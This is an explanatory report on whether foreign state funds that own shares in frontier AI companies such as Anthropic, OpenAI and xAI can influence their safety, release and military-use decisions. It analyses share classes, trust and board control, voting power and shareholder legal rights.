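# Whether Shareholding in a Frontier AI Company Gives Foreign States Influence over Its Safety and Deployment

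## Which states own shares in AI companies, and what influence would mean

Several foreign states own shares in the American companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They hold these shares mostly through sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, and sometimes through companies those funds back. Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Abu Dhabi has also invested in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Oman backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, before it merged with his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026. Norway's state fund owns shares in listed technology companies such as Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent), which train large models alongside their other business.

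These firms are frontier AI companies, meaning they train models at or near the most capable level of the day. They decide how to make the models safe, who may use them and what armed forces may do with them, and those decisions affect people far outside the United States. If owning shares gives a state some influence over these decisions, a country without its own frontier company could buy that influence. It would have to seek influence another way if shares give only a claim on profits.

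### Who holds what

A private company usually raises money in lettered rounds, selling new shares at an agreed price that implies a valuation for the whole company. Anthropic first ruled out Gulf money but later reversed that decision, and most of the state investors joined in three of its rounds. GIC, one of Singapore's two state funds, listed itself and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) among the significant investors in the $13 billion Series F of September 2025, which valued Anthropic at $183 billion (GIC, 2025). Five months later, GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the $30 billion Series G at a valuation of $380 billion (GIC, 2026). Combs reported in *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding* that MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, was another lead investor. Anthropic also named QIA and Temasek, Singapore's other state fund, as investors in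 the round.

Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in its Series H in May 2026. It named GIC, MGX and Temasek as investors but did not name QIA. Darasha reported that QIA also took part, its third round in a row.

Less is public about state holdings in OpenAI. Khan reported in September 2025, in *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals*, that MGX had made an "additional major investment" in the round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, but gave no amount. Hancock (2026) traced state money in xAI to two rounds in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*: QIA and Oman's fund joined the Series C of December 2024, and HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, put $3 billion into the $20 billion Series E of February 2026. HUMAIN's holding later converted into SpaceX shares.

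| Investor | Company | Purchases | Size of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Series G, February 2026 ($30bn round); Series H, May 2026 ($65bn round) | Undisclosed |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | 2025 round at a $300bn valuation, on top of an earlier purchase | Undisclosed |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | xAI's last funding round | Undisclosed |
| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic | Series F, September 2025 ($13bn round); Series G; Series H | Undisclosed |
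| QIA (Qatar) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Series C, December 2024 | Undisclosed |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Series F, G and H; over $4.5bn in all | About 1%, according to one unnamed person |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | Series G and H | Undisclosed |
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now SpaceX shares | $3bn of the $20bn Series E, February 2026 | Undisclosed; "significant" minority holder by its own account |
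| Oman Investment Authority | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Series C, December 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | Listed companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | Purchases on the stock market over many years | The fund publishes a figure for each company |

The table records purchases, and a fund may have sold its shares since. Selling has become easier for two of the three companies, because SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic on 19 November. OpenAI remains private and is widely expected to list next year, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026).

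The state funds' stakes are undisclosed, but each was very probably below 5 per cent. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* explained that Anthropic's prospectus did not have to name outside investors who held less than 5 per cent and were not selling, and that Amazon and Alphabet were the only significant outside shareholders it disclosed. The size of the Series H round also supports this estimate. All its buyers together received about 6.7 per cent of the company ($65 billion out of $965 billion). Large cloud companies provided $15 billion of that money, which they had already committed. That leaves roughly 5.2 per cent for the other investors, about thirty of whom Anthropic named.

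GIC's stake is the only one with a reported size. *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Business Times, put it at about 1 per cent, citing a single anonymous source; GIC declined to comment. The figure is plausible. $4.5 billion would have bought 2.5 per cent of Anthropic at the Series F price and just under 0.5 per cent at the Series H price, so a buyer who spread that sum over three rounds could have ended up with near 1 per cent.

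The word "significant" deserves more caution in HUMAIN's case. Its $3 billion made up 15 per cent of xAI's funding round, but its shares are now in SpaceX, a far larger company that was heading for a listing at $1.77 trillion when Hancock wrote. Even if HUMAIN's holding had grown fivefold in value by then, it would have been less than 1 per cent of SpaceX.

### The funds and their governments

Of these investors, MGX has the closest ties to a government's security leadership. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, and that it is working towards more than $100 billion in assets. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, and Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, founded it in 2024. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) notes that its chairman is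 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He is also deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. Khan's account suggests that the post is not ceremonial, since Sheikh Tahnoon chaired the board meeting that reviewed and endorsed MGX's large investments, including the new money for OpenAI.

QIA invests on behalf of the State of Qatar and manages more than $580 billion, so Anthropic is one of many holdings. Darasha lists a Latin American digital bank among its recent purchases. The Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, backs HUMAIN. GIC manages Singapore's foreign reserves, and the country's finance ministry owns Temasek, though both present themselves as commercial investors. A unit of Norway's central bank runs Norway's fund under rules set by the finance ministry, and the fund buys small stakes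 in thousands of companies worldwide.

A fund whose chairman also runs national security can pursue the state's aims fairly directly, but this also gives officials in Washington more reason to limit what it may do with its shares. A fund that is more independent of its government worries those officials less, but its managers are accountable for returns and have little reason to give up any of them over a dispute about model testing.

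The Gulf states' public targets for AI are economic. Hancock reports that Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12 per cent of its national output by the end of the decade, and that the UAE wants 40 per cent by 2031. A state with those targets has reason to buy AI shares even if it never expects to affect safety rules.

### What a share gives its owner

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally carries a vote and an economic right, which is a claim on the profits the company pays out and on the value of the share at sale. Shareholders vote mainly to elect directors, and on a few large matters such as a merger. They do not vote on whether to release a model or accept a customer. Executives make most of those decisions, and directors oversee them.

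A company can also separate voting rights from economic rights by creating classes of shares that carry different amounts of each. According to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), Amazon owns 14.7 per cent of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7 per cent, all of it in a class without votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, owned by the founders' company, that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and no economic rights. A percentage like the one for GIC therefore measures a claim on money, and the voting power that comes with it depends on the share class.

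### What counts as influence

In this report, a shareholder has influence if the company makes a different decision than it otherwise would have, because of what the shareholder did or what people at the company expected it to do.

Profit does not count as influence under that test. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) put the company's market value at $1.3 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, so if GIC does own 1 per cent of Anthropic, its stake was then worth about $13 billion. GIC would have made the same gain if it had never spoken to anyone there. Goodwill alone does not count either. A minister who can get the chief executive on the telephone has a chance to influence the company, but has not done so if the company then does what it had already planned.

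A ministry that buys Claude or ChatGPT on the terms open to everyone is only a customer. If a company let that ministry use a restricted model because the ministry's government owned shares, this would be influence, since the shareholding would have changed the company's decision about who gets access.

After Series H, MGX declared its support for Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", The National reported. (Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside a model.) This statement shows that MGX agreed with Anthropic's plans, but not that it changed them, because Anthropic had already listed safety and interpretability research first among the uses of the money in its own announcement, which MGX's statement follows almost phrase for phrase.

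A second source of confusion is that these states also do other business with the same companies. G42 is building a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and others, and GIC formed a partnership with Anthropic in August 2026 to build data centres. If OpenAI made a concession to Abu Dhabi, the land, electricity and capital for the campus might explain it as well as the shares do, or better, and a state could offer all of those without owning any part of OpenAI.

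The absence of a record does not prove that an investor had no influence. Executives might drop a plan because they expect that a large investor would otherwise stay out of the next funding round, and no letter, vote or minute would record it. Assurances from the company do not settle the matter either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day of the listing that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". This is a statement of intent from the person whose conduct is in question, so it deserves limited weight.

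### Three kinds of decision

Three kinds of decisions are at issue. Safety rules cover the tests a model must pass before release, the results that would stop a release, and the safeguards against misuse. Release and customer access covers which models a company sells, when, in which countries, to whom, and with which capabilities switched off. Military use covers whether a company sells to armed forces, to which ones, and what the contract forbids them to do.

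A foreign shareholder faces different competitors for influence over safety rules, customer access and military use. Companies write most of their safety rules themselves, so the shareholder has to persuade people inside the company. The United States government can overrule the company on customer access. It is also the main military customer, and has obvious reasons to keep other states from influencing decisions about military use.

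### From a share to a decision

For a state's shares to change one of these decisions, each of the following has to hold. Each can fail.

1. The share has to carry a usable right. It may belong to a class without votes, or its votes may be too few to elect a single director. Small shareholders have some lesser rights, for instance to inspect certain company records, but these stop well short of a veto.
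2. The host state, meaning the state whose law governs the company (in most cases here the United States), has to let the foreign investor keep that right. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, known as CFIUS, reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. To get a purchase through, an investor may have to give up a board seat or access to technical information.
3. The investor has to want to use the right for something besides its return. A fund may simply never ask.
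4. The pressure has to reach the people who decide. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint executives, and executives and their staff write the safety rules and sign the contracts. Anyone along that line can decline to pass the wish on.
5. The decision has to belong to the company. Under an export control, for example, a company needs a government licence before a product, technology or model may go to foreign persons, and no shareholder can vote that requirement away.
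6. The investor has to keep the share. A host state can expropriate it, either by taking it openly or through measures that leave the owner with little of its value or use.

An investor whose shares carry no votes can still make further investment conditional on a change of policy, which works to the extent that the company needs the money. Anthropic needed a great deal of outside money through May 2026. The Irish Times reported that it had about $230 billion in cash after the listing, and the company indicated that it would probably not sell new shares again for the foreseeable future.

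## Votes and board seats in the leading AI companies

Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot decide an ordinary shareholder vote, even if they all vote together, because the seven co-founders hold a majority of the general votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. Anthropic described this arrangement in the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left it unchanged.

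The company then listed under this arrangement, on final terms reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range of $70 to $78 set on 10 November, and began trading on Nasdaq the next day. It sold about 980 million shares and raised $81.3 billion, a total that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) confirms. Most existing holders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days. For holders of more than 0.5 per cent, which would include GIC if its reported stake is accurate, the restriction lasts up to 365 days, with some exceptions.

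Anthropic also raised $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. These companies make chips or rent out computing power, so Anthropic depends on them more than on most of its investors. But the shares they bought carry no votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever* (2026).

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic right |
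|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share; 49.9% of general votes between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
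| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

General votes elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and decide shareholder proposals and most other shareholder questions. The co-founders cast the Class F vote through a company, Founder LLC. Each continuing founder has one vote in that company, according to the Financial Express article *Anthropic IPO: Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?* (2026), so any four of the seven can decide the Class F vote.

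This control does not depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own. New share sales cannot dilute Class F (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and could give away 98 per cent and still have a say in the controlling vote.

The founders also have votes from their roughly 1.7 billion Class A shares. Anthropic's value of roughly $1.1 trillion at the offer price implies about 13.3 billion shares in all. Subtracting the non-voting shares of Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund leaves about 8.6 billion Class A shares, so the founders own roughly a fifth of them. If they vote together, they have about 60 per cent of the general votes (50.1 plus a fifth of 49.9).

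Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A state fund that bought part of Amazon's stake would therefore receive votes that Amazon does not have. Those votes would be part of the same 49.9 per cent, so they would dilute the votes of other Class A holders without reducing the founders' majority.

### What a 2 per cent holding can change

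Suppose a state fund owned 2 per cent of Class A. At the offer price this would cost about $14 billion, roughly three times what GIC has put into Anthropic. The fund would have about 1 per cent of the general votes (0.02 × 49.9 per cent) and no vote on the four directors the trust elects.

Even 1 per cent overstates the fund's power, because a vote matters only if it can change a result. The Banzhaf index measures how often it can. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, made the idea well known in 1965 by criticising the county board of Nassau, New York. At one time the board's six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a motion, and no motion could pass without two of them, so the other three could never affect the result, although one of them had a tenth of the votes.

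A voter's index is the fraction of the other voters' possible yes-and-no combinations in which the motion passes if this voter votes yes and fails if this voter votes no. With *n* voters in all, the others can vote in 2^(*n*−1) combinations, so the index is the number of combinations that meet this condition divided by 2^(*n*−1).

In a company with a hundred shareholders who own 1 per cent each, a shareholder is decisive only when exactly 50 of the other 99 vote yes. That happens in about 8 per cent of the possible combinations, so each shareholder's index is 0.08. At Anthropic, Founder LLC holds 50.1 per cent of the votes, so it decides every result and its index is 1. The fund's vote never changes the result, so its index is zero, and it would still be zero if the fund owned half of Class A.

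The index treats every combination as equally likely, but shareholders do not vote at random, so it is less reliable for measuring small amounts of power. A shareholder with a score of zero, however, cannot change the outcome no matter how the others vote. Anthropic likewise warns investors in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

The word "generally" allows for exceptions. If a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree, Class F votes in the same proportions as Class A, so the side that wins among Class A holders wins the vote. Seven founders voting yes or no cannot tie unless one abstains, but six can, so a deadlock will become more likely after the first founder leaves. In a deadlock, the fund's 2 per cent would count in full, although the founders would still vote about a fifth of the Class A shares.

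Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, also gives a class of shares its own vote on charter changes that would damage its special rights. The founders' 50.1 per cent does not count in that vote. The fund would have 2 per cent of the Class A vote and could join others in voting against such a change.

A supermajority rule would also give outsiders some weight. If a change needed two-thirds of the general votes, Founder LLC would need another 16.6 percentage points from Class A holders, and the founders' own Class A shares would supply about 10 of them. Blocking the change would require two-thirds of the Class A votes, which is more than four-fifths of the votes held by non-founders. A fund with 1 per cent of the votes would be decisive only if the other supporters fell short by 1 point or less.

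Class votes and supermajority requirements let shareholders block changes to a company's governing documents. They do not allow a fund to initiate those changes, or to block a model release or military contract.

### The trust, and who can overrule it

The trust is meant to have five trustees, and Lichtenberg counts four in office. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank in Washington; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on national security. The trustees choose their own successors, so shareholders cannot elect them.

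The trustees' power is also indirect. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, but they can replace a majority of the directors, who can, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A trustee who thought a model unsafe would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them with people who would. A foreign government could try to persuade a trustee too, but owning shares would give it no better standing to do so than a government without shares.

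Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The employees' say in this probably comes from Class E, which gives them votes on specified protections. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

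That earlier override was not in the company's charter. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from shortly before the listing, found that the charter at the time allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. From this, loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

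If founders and employees can overrule the trust on their own, as Mowshowitz reads it, they can strengthen or weaken the company's main safety body without asking a foreign fund or any other outside investor. A state that hoped the trust would protect careful testing could not then defend it with Class A votes.

### After the founders leave

Class F disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in Founder LLC. Five of them would have to leave, which could take decades. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

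At that point, the fund's 2 per cent of Class A would become 2 per cent of the general votes, and no single holder would automatically outvote it. Those votes would still elect only the minority of directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would also split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Shareholders who wanted new directors would therefore have to win elections over several years, and on a board of seven they would still fill only three seats, while the trust would fill four.

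Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow the company's rules on its public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

### OpenAI

A shareholder in OpenAI has even less say over who sits on the board. A restructuring completed in October 2025 turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation under a non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time. Under the Banzhaf calculation, every investor therefore scores zero on the appointment of directors, including Microsoft, which held about 27 per cent of the company after the restructuring.

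The Foundation received about 26 per cent, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47 per cent. Later share sales have diluted those percentages, but the Foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake. Investors such as MGX gained financially because the restructuring replaced their capped rights to profit with ordinary shares, which have no cap.

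The Foundation also has a safety and security committee, which Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired at the time of the restructuring. It can require the company to add safeguards and can stop a model's release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments to keep this committee before they agreed not to oppose the restructuring. They also secured a rule that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. An investor therefore cannot argue that a delayed release breaches a duty to protect its profits.

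The committee depends on people willing to use its power against colleagues. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the directors would largely have had to supervise themselves.

OpenAI's history also shows that formal control can matter little in a crisis. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no vote on the decision. It offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Microsoft had influence because it could employ the staff and supply the computers they needed. A sovereign wealth fund that owns a small stake and runs no AI laboratory could not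 have made that offer.

### SpaceX, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

In three of the four listed companies, founders hold most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Before SpaceX merged with xAI, Elon Musk had about 79 per cent of SpaceX's votes but a much smaller share of its equity, and he kept control when the company listed in June. HUMAIN and QIA bought shares in xAI when Musk already controlled it, and they now own shares in a larger company where he can outvote them. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024.

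Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta, so the calculation for Anthropic applies there without change. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes, roughly a quarter each. While they vote together, every other shareholder scores zero. If they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide the result, and Norway's fund would have a small influence on it. Alphabet also sells a class of shares with no votes, so part of any fund's holding may carry none.

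Microsoft has one class of shares, each carrying one vote. It has no controlling shareholder, and its largest holders are investment managers that each own less than a tenth of the shares. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns somewhat more than 1 per cent, so its vote could in theory decide a result (its Banzhaf score is above zero). In practice it rarely does, because directors usually win re-election by wide margins. Shareholder votes at Microsoft can affect only Microsoft's own models and its sales of other companies' models. They cannot affect OpenAI's safety rules, because Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI gives it no power to appoint directors there.

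| Company | Who can choose most of the directors | Votes on shares held by outside investors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust; the co-founders normally decide the remaining seats | One per Class A share, never a majority together |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of them | None on the appointment of directors |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk | One per ordinary share |
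| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | One per ordinary share |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | One or none, depending on the class |
| Microsoft | No single holder | One per share |

A state's votes therefore have some influence only in the company with the most widely spread ownership. Norway's fund is also the least likely of these investors to use its votes for a government's purposes, because it holds thousands of small stakes under published rules.

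### Directors and observers from state funds

A fund without enough votes to elect a director can still get a board seat by agreement, usually as a condition of investing. None of the state funds had a seat on Anthropic's board just before the listing. The analysis by loops accounts for all seven seats in early October 2026. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was vacant.

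Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the American venture capital firm Spark Capital, held the last seat. The holders of voting preferred shares had elected her. Preferred shares are the kind that private investors usually buy in funding rounds. Under an earlier charter, some matters listed in a confidential agreement needed approval from either her or 61 per cent of the directors. This was the closest Anthropic's outside investors came to a veto. After the listing, the general votes fill the seats that the trust does not control, so the founders decide who gets those seats.

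OpenAI had no director from a state fund when it restructured. One of its directors, Adebayo Ogunlesi, runs Global Infrastructure Partners, a BlackRock-owned investment firm that has invested in data centres alongside MGX. MGX therefore has a business connection to a board member, but he does not represent it. At SpaceX, Musk has enough votes to decide whether any investor gets a seat. Norway's fund does not normally ask for board seats in listed companies.

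A board observer attends meetings and reads the board's papers but has no vote. Observers are harder to rule out than directors because companies grant observer seats in private agreements and need not announce them. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI for several months after the 2023 leadership crisis and gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the relationship. No state investor has announced an observer seat at Anthropic or OpenAI. Asking for one would also make a US security review of a foreign government's fund more likely.

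### Whether insulation makes the companies safer

Anthropic's supporters can make a reasonable case for limiting shareholders' power. Safety work can delay a product or rule out a sale, and investors who bought shares for profit might use their votes to prevent that. Anthropic tells investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if that lowers the share price. Because the founders hold a majority of the votes, investors who dislike such a decision cannot vote it down, and a foreign government with shares could not use its votes to secure weaker safeguards or special access.

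The same majority also protects the founders if they themselves become careless. According to KSL, Anthropic uses an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and corporate governance committee. On most listed boards, only independent directors could serve on that committee. The trust is the main check on the founders, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Its current members know a great deal about public health, economics, physics and defence, but none is known mainly for AI safety research.

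Lichtenberg reports some evidence that founder control does not hurt investors. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures measure only shareholder returns, and a company can reward its shareholders while taking risks with everyone else. Founders of unusually promising companies may also find it easier to insist on extra votes, in which case the votes did not cause the returns.

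A company insulated from its shareholders also still faces most commercial pressure. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. The company has large cash reserves, but it needs fast-growing sales to pay for these commitments, and it can fall behind its rivals if it releases models late. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as less firm, with Anthropic accepting outside evaluators on its own but slowing down further only if the whole industry did.

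Insulating the founders from shareholders therefore probably gives some protection against impatient investors, but much less against the pressure to keep selling products. The case for giving ordinary shareholders more power is not strong either, because most of them bought shares to make money and have no particular reason to demand slower releases. A better check on the founders would be a trust with more expertise in AI safety that they and their employees could not overrule. Under the present rules, a state investor would have the same number of votes whether it wanted stricter or looser testing.

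## What a small shareholder can demand: information, resolutions, lawsuits and sale

A state fund that cannot win a vote still has the rights American law gives small shareholders to inspect certain company records, put a proposal to the other shareholders, sue the directors, and sell its shares. Norway's fund is the best test of what these rights achieve, because it owns voting shares in several AI companies and publishes its votes.

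### Inspecting the records

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both Delaware corporations, and section 220 of the state's corporation law lets a shareholder of any size inspect a company's books and records. The shareholder must send a written demand under oath and have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. A "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing is enough, according to the law firm Cooley (2025).

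Before 2025, Delaware courts often ordered companies to give shareholders emails and text messages, some of them many years old. On 25 March 2025 the state narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records by limiting "books and records" to a fixed list of formal documents. The list includes the charter and bylaws, the minutes of shareholder and board meetings, and the papers the directors received (Perkins Coie, 2025). It leaves out informal email (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, 2025). A court can order more if the company lacks minutes and other core records, or if the shareholder shows a compelling need and strong evidence that specific extra documents are essential.

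If QIA suspected that Anthropic's directors had approved a model despite a failed safety test, it could ask for the minutes of the meeting and the papers the directors read beforehand. It would probably not get the test logs, or the messages in which engineers argued about them. If the results never reached the board, the minutes would show only that the directors had not discussed them. That might help a lawsuit, but QIA would learn little about the model.

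The company may also redact irrelevant passages, require confidentiality and set reasonable limits on how the documents are used (Goodwin, 2025). A state fund therefore might not be allowed to pass them to its government. Section 220 does not cover SpaceX, which reincorporated in Texas in 2024, or Microsoft, which is a Washington corporation.

### Suing over the public benefit

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are public benefit corporations. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, only shareholders who own enough shares can sue to enforce their directors' balancing duty. Someone harmed by a model cannot sue under that section unless they also own enough shares.

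The plaintiffs must together own 2 per cent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, roughly one in every 550,000 of the company's shares, so every state fund known to have invested there could very probably meet the test alone. OpenAI is not listed, so plaintiffs would need the full 2 per cent, which would have been $6 billion of shares even at its 2025 valuation of $300 billion.

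Winning such a lawsuit is much harder than qualifying to bring one. A director satisfies the balancing duty if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If Anthropic's board released a model a month earlier than outside testers advised, the plaintiffs would have to show that the directors had not informed themselves, had a personal stake, or had made a choice that no sensible person would approve. Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a personal stake. The statute also assigns no weights to the interests being balanced, so a judge has no formula for deciding that safety received too little weight.

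A shareholder who thought a delay too costly could bring the same kind of suit and would face the same difficulty. The law therefore mostly protects boards that follow a careful procedure, whichever way they decide. The practical risks to a board are publicity, legal expense and documents that may become public.

HUMAIN may not even be able to sue on SpaceX's behalf. Since 2025, Texas has allowed listed companies to require shareholders to hold at least 3 per cent of the shares to bring such a suit, and HUMAIN probably owns less than 1 per cent.

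### Putting a question to other shareholders

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets a shareholder place a short proposal in the materials that a listed company sends out before its annual meeting. A shareholder qualifies with $2,000 of shares held for three years or $25,000 held for one year. Most proposals ask for a report or a policy and are only advisory, because state law leaves management of the company to its directors. The board can ignore a proposal even if a majority votes for it, although directors may then lose votes at the next election.

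The shareholder-proposal rule is now in doubt. Companies may exclude proposals on several grounds, such as that they concern ordinary business, and SEC staff used to review those exclusions when a company asked. In November 2025 the staff stopped assessing most of the arguments for exclusion, though companies could still obtain a letter of "no objection". The staff ended those letters too in August 2026, according to Skadden's *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder Proposal Process* (2026). Companies must still tell the SEC and the shareholder why they are excluding a proposal.

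Some shareholders have sued when companies excluded their proposals. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counted five such lawsuits in one month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. The proposal, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), would leave the regulation of shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. The SEC set a 60-day comment period, and the rule stays in force unless the SEC adopts the change.

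Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, complains of a "tyranny of the minority". Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* reports that one individual was responsible for about 41 per cent of the proposals that went to a vote in the 2025–2026 season, and that only 8 per cent of his won a majority. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*, the SEC also objects that the shareholder proposal rule gives shareholders bargaining leverage. That leverage is much of the rule's value to an investor seeking influence, because a board may concede something to have a proposal withdrawn.

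Without the rule, most shareholders would have to prepare and distribute their own materials to win votes. Norway's fund could easily afford this, but many of the investors whose proposals it votes on could not. Church funds, pension plans and small investment firms filed six of the ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet in 2026, and conservative advocacy groups filed the rest.

### How Norway's fund votes

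At Alphabet's meeting on 5 June 2026, the proposal most closely related to military use was item 11, which asked for a report on whether gaps in the company's oversight could allow its products to help governments with surveillance, censorship and targeting. The proposal cited Project Nimbus, Google's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government (Nolan, 2026, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*).

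Zevin Asset Management, an investment firm, led a coalition of more than 40 investors that supported the proposal and directly held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares. Norway's fund, a far larger owner, also backed it. HoldingsIntel's *Position history for NORGES BANK's holdings in ALPHABET INC* lists voting shares worth $30.5 billion at the end of 2025.

The table combines the votes published by Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's fund, with the results in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The last column estimates the result without the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and nearly all belong to insiders.

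| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Norway's vote | Support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of customer and user data (item 11) | For | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter | Against | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | For | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on oversight of data used to develop AI | Against | 12.2% | 37.6% |
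| One vote per share | For | 31.1% | 95.9% |

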